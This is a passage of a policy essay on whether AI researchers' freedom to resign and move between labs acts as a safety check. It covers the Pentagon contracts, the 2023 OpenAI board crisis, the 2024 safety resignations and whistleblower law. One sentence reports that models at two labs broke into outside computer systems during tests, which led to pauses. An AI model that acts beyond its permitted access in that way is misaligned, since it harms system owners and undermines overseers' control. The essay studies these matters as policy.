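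OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway. Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led its work on hardware and robotics, left over the dispute. Other employees objected, and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then apologized for the deal, which he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. The staff probably contributed to that partial retreat, but so did the customers.

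Google conceded less. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, later rising to about 1,000. Google told staff that it "proudly" works with the military. Legal experts thought its contract was less restrictive than OpenAI's, since it apparently requires Google to remove safeguards that get in the government's way. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said he had tried for two months to prevent the agreement.

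Google's parent company had about 85,000 employees in 2018 and about 190,000 by the end of 2025, so the share who signed fell from roughly 5% to 0.5%. An engineer who had resigned over Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened tech workers' position, and that Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network after the earlier protest. Some staff did not know about the 2026 letter. Refusing would also have hurt Google more this time. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and ordered defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms.

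Even the victory of 2018 did not last. Google removed its pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it.

The 2026 dispute also shows how a hiring pact could weaken objectors. Among the leading American labs involved, only Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms. If it had belonged to a pact with Google and OpenAI, Google and OpenAI employees who objected could not have moved there.

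### The departures that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, OpenAI's vice president of research, left in late 2020 with several senior colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the next year. They had wanted OpenAI to give safety more weight as its models grew stronger, and some had lost confidence in its leaders. They issued no public ultimatum. Amodei later said that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to pursue your own with people you trust.

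The departure of Anthropic's founders did not noticeably slow OpenAI, which released ChatGPT about two years later. Their new company may have changed the industry by example. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safety measures to stronger capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. But the British government was also pressing the labs for such policies before its AI safety summit in November 2023, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

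The founders also had ordinary reasons to want their own company, and by leaving they added a strong competitor to the race. Nobody can know whether the public gained, because that depends on what OpenAI would have done if they had stayed.

### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The most successful threat to quit complicates the case for valuing such threats as a safety check. OpenAI's nonprofit board existed to keep the company to its mission of benefiting humanity, even at investors' expense. On November 17, 2023, the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

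The staff's threat to quit was credible because Microsoft had offered them jobs at matching pay, and almost all of them had promised to leave together. OpenAI could not have replaced them. Microsoft and other investors also pressed for Altman's return.

The board had explained very little, so the employees may have sincerely believed it was destroying the company. A law firm's review later found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, while Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said he had repeatedly withheld information from the board. But the employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. A collapse would have made those shares nearly worthless.

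A rule that stopped Microsoft from hiring OpenAI's staff would have strengthened OpenAI's board against their threat to quit. The episode is the best evidence that such threats can weaken oversight as well as support it. Staff can use the threat to get whatever most of them want, and those who hold valuable stock may want the company to grow quickly. Any government or board that ordered a lab to pause could face a similar revolt if researchers could continue the same work at a competitor. An order that covered every lab would remove that option without restricting anyone's choice of employer.

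### OpenAI's exit terms and the safety resignations of 2024

OpenAI had also made it expensive for employees to leave and speak freely. In May 2024, Vox reported that the company asked departing employees to promise never to criticize it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, had refused to sign, although he said his shares made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

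Within a week of the report, Altman apologized and OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's earned shares. It also released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo's refusal helped expose the terms, but the press coverage probably did more to end them. Dropping them also didn't require OpenAI to delay any models.

The safety researchers who resigned that spring wanted computing power, which would cost more. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling AI much smarter than people, complained that the team had struggled to get it. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by mid-2023. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Leike's parting message that safety had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same week.

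OpenAI broke up the team and, within two weeks, formed a new safety committee that included Altman. By August, according to Kokotajlo, nearly half of the roughly 30 people who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. The resignations brought OpenAI much bad publicity but did not restore the team's computing power.

Leike started at Anthropic before the end of May. A one-year non-compete would have kept him, one of the field's best-known safety researchers, out of any competing lab until 2025. It would not have protected his team at OpenAI, which had not been getting what it needed even before he left.

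### Resignations and letters since 2025

In April 2025 twelve former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their objections to the company's plan to end its nonprofit's control. The next month OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. The attorneys general of California and Delaware had the power to block the plan and had been negotiating with the company, so they probably influenced the decision more than the former employees did. Still, people bound by the old exit terms would have found it much riskier to oppose the plan in public.

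*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that more safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic in February 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the July call for government help in developing tools to slow AI, had 1,171 signatures at one count and later more than 1,300. It is weak evidence about how much leverage researchers get from threatening to quit, because nobody threatened to do so and several of the labs' leaders signed.

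Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September drew far more attention. He had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said that neither company was acting responsibly. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development.

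Two senior colleagues who stayed at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what Coxon had said. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the company's more senior employees were more worried. In the following days, the heads of frontier labs called for a slowdown. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say in *AISN #81* that these calls further increased public attention to AI risk.

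Changes in what the labs did are harder to find. Both companies had already paused some work after their models broke into outside computer systems during tests. Nolan describes pauses in training, while Huamani mentions only a pause in some evaluations. OpenAI had begun training a much more powerful model on August 28, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's index by November.

David Robinson had resigned from OpenAI by early October. He had helped write its policy on dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. He called for safeguards closer to those in nuclear power and aviation, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it already pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

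Staff have had most success when they asked for something the lab could easily grant, or when nearly all of them were prepared to quit. Individual resignations over the pace of development have drawn public attention but won few visible concessions, perhaps because many of those who resign work on safety. A lab can train its next model without the person who writes its safety reports, but it would struggle without the people who run the training. That gives the people who run the training the most leverage, though they seem to use it for safety less often.

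However, public cases probably understate the threat's effect. A manager who delays a release because a key researcher might leave has no reason to say so publicly, and if the threat works, nobody resigns. Nobody knows how often such delays happen.

### Whether departures make the labs worse

When a worried researcher resigns, the lab may hire someone who worries less. After the departures of 2024, OpenAI had fewer staff likely to object to the next risky decision. If such people keep gathering at Anthropic, other labs will have fewer internal critics. This is a real drawback of free movement, and the same one as in Hirschman's example of the declining school.

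But a restraint would not necessarily keep those critics effective. Leike's team could not get the computing power it wanted while its leaders were still at OpenAI, and a lab that ignores people who can leave is unlikely to pay more attention once they can't. Departures can also encourage those who remain to speak. In East Germany in 1989, growing emigration helped prompt people who wanted to stay to protest for reform. Hubinger and Marks reacted similarly to Coxon's resignation, on a much smaller scale.

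Another objection is that most researchers move for money, computing power or more interesting work. A lab that loses 50 people in a year may not know that five of them left over safety, so it learns little from the total. But those five also rely on competition for staff to get job offers, and would have nowhere to go if rivals stopped bidding for researchers. Researchers who leave can also state their reasons publicly, as Coxon and Robinson did, unless their contracts forbid it.

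Researchers who quit may also start another lab that joins the race, as Anthropic's founders did. In Gan's model of the race, going from two labs to three raises the risk of catastrophe from 53% to 75%. If Anthropic's founders added a third serious competitor without making the other two more careful, their departure may have done more harm than good.

That argument counts more against founding new labs than against moving to existing ones. Leike's move to Anthropic did not increase the number of competitors. A hiring pact would block moves like his but leave researchers free to start companies, so it could push those who leave on principle towards the more dangerous choice. Gan also assumes that every lab has the same priorities, but someone who leaves over safety may run a more careful lab. Anthropic's safety ratings give some support to this possibility, though how quickly it develops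 AI is a reason to doubt it.

### Whether whistleblower law could replace the threat

If the law protected researchers who report dangers, they might have less need to threaten to leave. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes several kinds of whistleblower law. Some only let employees sue an employer that retaliates, while others also pay people who report wrongdoing. The American securities regulator's whistleblower program recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, according to *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026).

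In the same study's 30 cases, more than 90% of whistleblowers were insiders, and only 13% reported anonymously. Reporting harmed their careers in 43% to 57% of the cases, and four received death threats. These rates may not hold for a typical report, because well-documented cases may be more dramatic than most. But a whistleblower who has lost her standing with one employer needs another to hire her, and a non-compete or a hiring pact would make that harder. Whistleblower protection therefore works better when people can also move to another employer.

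California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of frontier models from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that her company has broken the act or poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines such a risk as one that could contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. She can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

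These protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who trains models and notices something alarming may have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects reports of lawbreaking. SB 53 also does not protect someone who goes to the press. Many people who resigned complained mainly that their lab was moving too fast, but a researcher with that concern may have no specific danger or violation to report.

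The European Union's rules are broader in some respects. Its AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act, and the European Commission's AI Office runs a channel for reporting them. The directive covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff. It also protects people who go public if the authorities fail to act or the danger to the public is imminent. But most frontier researchers work in California or London, where the directive doesn't apply as employment law, and researchers would still need a breach to report.

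Some staff have asked for more than either law provides. In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". It asked the labs to stop enforcing bans on criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It also asked them to support open criticism, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. These commitments would cover lawful but dangerous conduct, which most whistleblower laws miss, but staff would have to rely on the labs to keep their promises.

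Labs also have real secrets to protect, so any right to speak is hard to define. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) relays reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The account does not show that they were whistleblowers. But if an employer alone decides what counts as sensitive, worried staff may not know what they can safely tell anyone.

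Even a perfect whistleblower law would not replace researchers' threat to quit. A whistleblower's report changes nothing until an official acts on it, and at present neither Britain's AI Security Institute nor its American counterpart can order a lab to stop. When several people who run a lab's training leave, the lab loses capacity at once, whether or not any official agrees with them.

### Whether a safety exemption could preserve the threat

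A restraint could instead exempt people who leave over safety. An exemption only for those who join a government, a nonprofit or another lab's safety team would mostly help safety researchers, whose departure hurts a lab least.

More of the threat would survive if the restraint lapsed whenever an employer failed to promptly disprove a departing researcher's concern. But each researcher would still have to state her objection and wait for a decision, possibly while her employer questioned her motives. Collective threats would be weakened most. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees could all threaten to leave because each knew that a job was waiting. The threat would have been much less believable if each had first needed an official's approval.

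An exemption could depend on the lab's conduct instead of the researcher's motives. The restraint would end for all staff if the lab released a model without the tests it had promised, refused outside testing or weakened its published safety policy. Researchers would not have to prove why they were leaving, and a lab that broke a promise would risk losing its best people. A lab could avoid this by promising very little, so the rule would need to set a minimum safety policy that labs had to adopt before they could restrain anyone.
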